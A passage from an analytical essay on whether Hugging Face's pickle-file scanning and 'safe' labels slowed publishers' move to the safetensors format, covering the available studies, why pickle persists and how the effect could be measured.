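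The safetensors study gives little sign that scan results made owners complacent. Casey and colleagues sorted the discussions into five themes, covering safe ways to save models, updates to safetensors, particular models, everyday use and errors, and none of these is about scan labels. But this is weak evidence, because the researchers searched for posts that mentioned safetensors and so would have missed owners who saw the label "safe" and never thought about converting.

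A better argument for the charge is that the hub tends to warn the publishers who would have the most trouble converting, rather than those who could convert in a few minutes. Files of plain tensors are the easiest to convert, and they normally get the label "safe". Files with the other two labels are more likely to contain custom objects, which safetensors can't store.

The second group is large, since about two-thirds of the files with scan results in Qin and colleagues' count were labeled "safe". If Hugging Face had marked every pickle file as in an outdated format, all of these publishers would have had a reason to act. This argument about incentives assumes that publishers pay attention to the labels, which nobody has shown.

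Warnings can also encourage conversion. A publisher may not want visitors to see "caution" beside a model, and companies that followed Cloudsmith's first policy would refuse the model. Hugging Face's list of imports includes a link labeled "How to fix it?". But users learn to ignore warnings that are usually false alarms, and a publisher who does nothing about a warning faces only mild consequences.

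Scanning may have had more influence on Hugging Face than on its users. Without its scanning tools and warning labels, the company would have had a harder time defending its April 2024 decision to keep accepting pickle files. But Hugging Face described accepting the files while scanning and labeling them as a burden on its engineering and security teams, so maintaining the scanner also gave it a reason to want pickle files phased out.

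### Other reasons why pickle persists

Publishers had many reasons unrelated to scanning to keep pickle files. One is that removing old files can break programs that depend on them. Meta released Llama 4 in safetensors, for instance, but its repository for the earlier Llama 3.1 still offers a pickle copy as well. A survey that counts repositories containing pickle will include such repositories as long as those copies stay online.

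Some models also need features that safetensors lacks. Kellas and colleagues found that PyTorch's restricted loader can't fully load 15.4% of popular pickle-only repositories, and these include the clearest cases. Converting these models would mean separating the weights from the custom objects and rewriting the loading code. The 15.4% accounted for about a fifth of all downloads from pickle-only repositories.

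In the other 84.6% of repositories, every model used only imports that the restricted loader accepts. The loader allows a few things that safetensors can't store, such as Python sets, so not all of those models would convert cleanly. But most probably would, so technical obstacles account for only a minority of the pickle-only repositories.

Habit and neglect probably account for most of the rest. PyTorch still saves in pickle by default, so a publisher has to choose to use anything else. Kellas and colleagues found that 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only in pickle, as were more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel. These companies have security teams that know about pickle and engineers who could convert the files, so a label on Hugging Face is unlikely to have stopped them.

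Some libraries have also removed one source of pressure on publishers to move to safetensors. When PyTorch's restricted loader refuses a model, the user gets an error and may complain to the publisher. Libraries such as flair turn the restricted loader off, so their users never see the error.

PyTorch's restricted loader may also have slowed the move to safetensors a little. Once it became the default, loading plain weights from a pickle file was much less dangerous, and a publisher could reasonably see less need to convert. If safer ways of handling pickle delay its replacement, scanning is only one of the causes.

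Machine learning users are also often slow to change software when hub labels play no part. The Milan researchers found that after Keras 3.9.0 fixed serious security flaws, versions from 2023 were still downloaded far more than most newer ones. They offer this only as a hint, since automated systems may account for many of the downloads. But it suggests that many people would have been slow to leave pickle with or without a scanner.

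### Would the move have been faster without scanning?

No study isolates the effect of scanning on the move to safetensors. The format surveys cover a hub that was scanning files throughout, and the user survey covered users' comfort but not which files they chose or published.

Safetensors spread while the scanners were running, so scanning didn't stop the move altogether, but it could still have slowed it. Safetensors files also load faster, so the format might have spread for that reason while the security argument for it became less persuasive.

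The answer depends on what Hugging Face would have done instead of scanning. If it had banned pickle, popular models would certainly have changed format sooner, but many projects would have broken. It could also have accepted pickle files and done nothing about them, as several other hubs apparently did. Users would then have seen no "safe" labels, warnings or lists of imports. Some might have become more careful, but others would have had no reminder that pickle is dangerous, and publishers might not have converted any faster.

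Scanning probably mattered much less than the tools and defaults that publishers used. Publishers whose software already saves in safetensors don't need to feel pressure to convert. In the older repositories, an automatic tool created nearly all of the safetensors files. The few that publishers added in other ways mostly date from after November 2023, more than a year after the format's release. That timing roughly fits Hugging Face's plan to make transformers save in safetensors by default, although Casey and colleagues didn't test the connection.

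### How to measure the effect

Picklescan and safetensors both came out in September 2022, so there was no earlier period when publishers could choose safetensors on a hub without scanning. A simple comparison of conversions before and after picklescan is therefore impossible.

Comparing Hugging Face with other hubs wouldn't help much in working out whether scanning slowed the move to safetensors. ModelScope, a Chinese hub with about 80,000 models, is the nearest equivalent, but it has different users and it isn't clear what scanning it does. PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Qualcomm AI Hub have fewer than 500 models each, and many of those are also on Hugging Face. A publisher who converts a model for Hugging Face will probably upload the same file elsewhere.

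Researchers could test this better using the arrival of Guardian in October 2024. The scanner had a large backlog of existing repositories, so its results must have appeared on different repositories at different times. Researchers could compare conversions to safetensors among similar pickle-only repositories before and after the results appeared, using repositories still waiting for a scan as a comparison group.

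The comparison group is necessary because conversions were already becoming more common. Suppose that 4% of repositories converted in the six months before they got a Guardian result and 7% in the six months after. Without a comparison group, getting a result would seem to have encouraged conversion. But if the rate among repositories still waiting for a result rose from 4% to 9% over the same period, the scanned repositories' conversion rate would be two percentage points lower than expected.

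The researchers would have to analyze clean results and warnings separately, since a clean result might discourage conversion and a warning might encourage it. They would also need to check whether Hugging Face scanned popular repositories first, because those might convert at a different rate anyway. Since users could already see picklescan's results, the study would measure the effect of an additional scan result, not of scanning as a whole.

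The 685 pickle files that Qin and colleagues found without a valid scan result could provide a second test. If the results were missing because of the hub's scheduling and not because of anything the publishers did, these files would show how publishers behave without a label. Researchers could follow the files for a year and see whether they gained safetensors versions more often than similar files marked "safe".

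Hugging Face could get a clearer answer from an experiment. It could choose pickle-only repositories with clean scans and, for a random half, change the label from "safe" to "no known threats found". It would then send every owner the same conversion request and compare how many accepted in each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 14% to 17%, it would need about 2,300 repositories in each group. The conversion tool has already sent requests to 15 times that many repositories.

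Such an experiment could also show whether the label affects which file people download. In repositories that offer both formats, Hugging Face could vary the label on the pickle file in the same way and count how many people downloaded each file. Outside researchers can trace conversions through each repository's public history, but only Hugging Face is likely to have records of which file people download.
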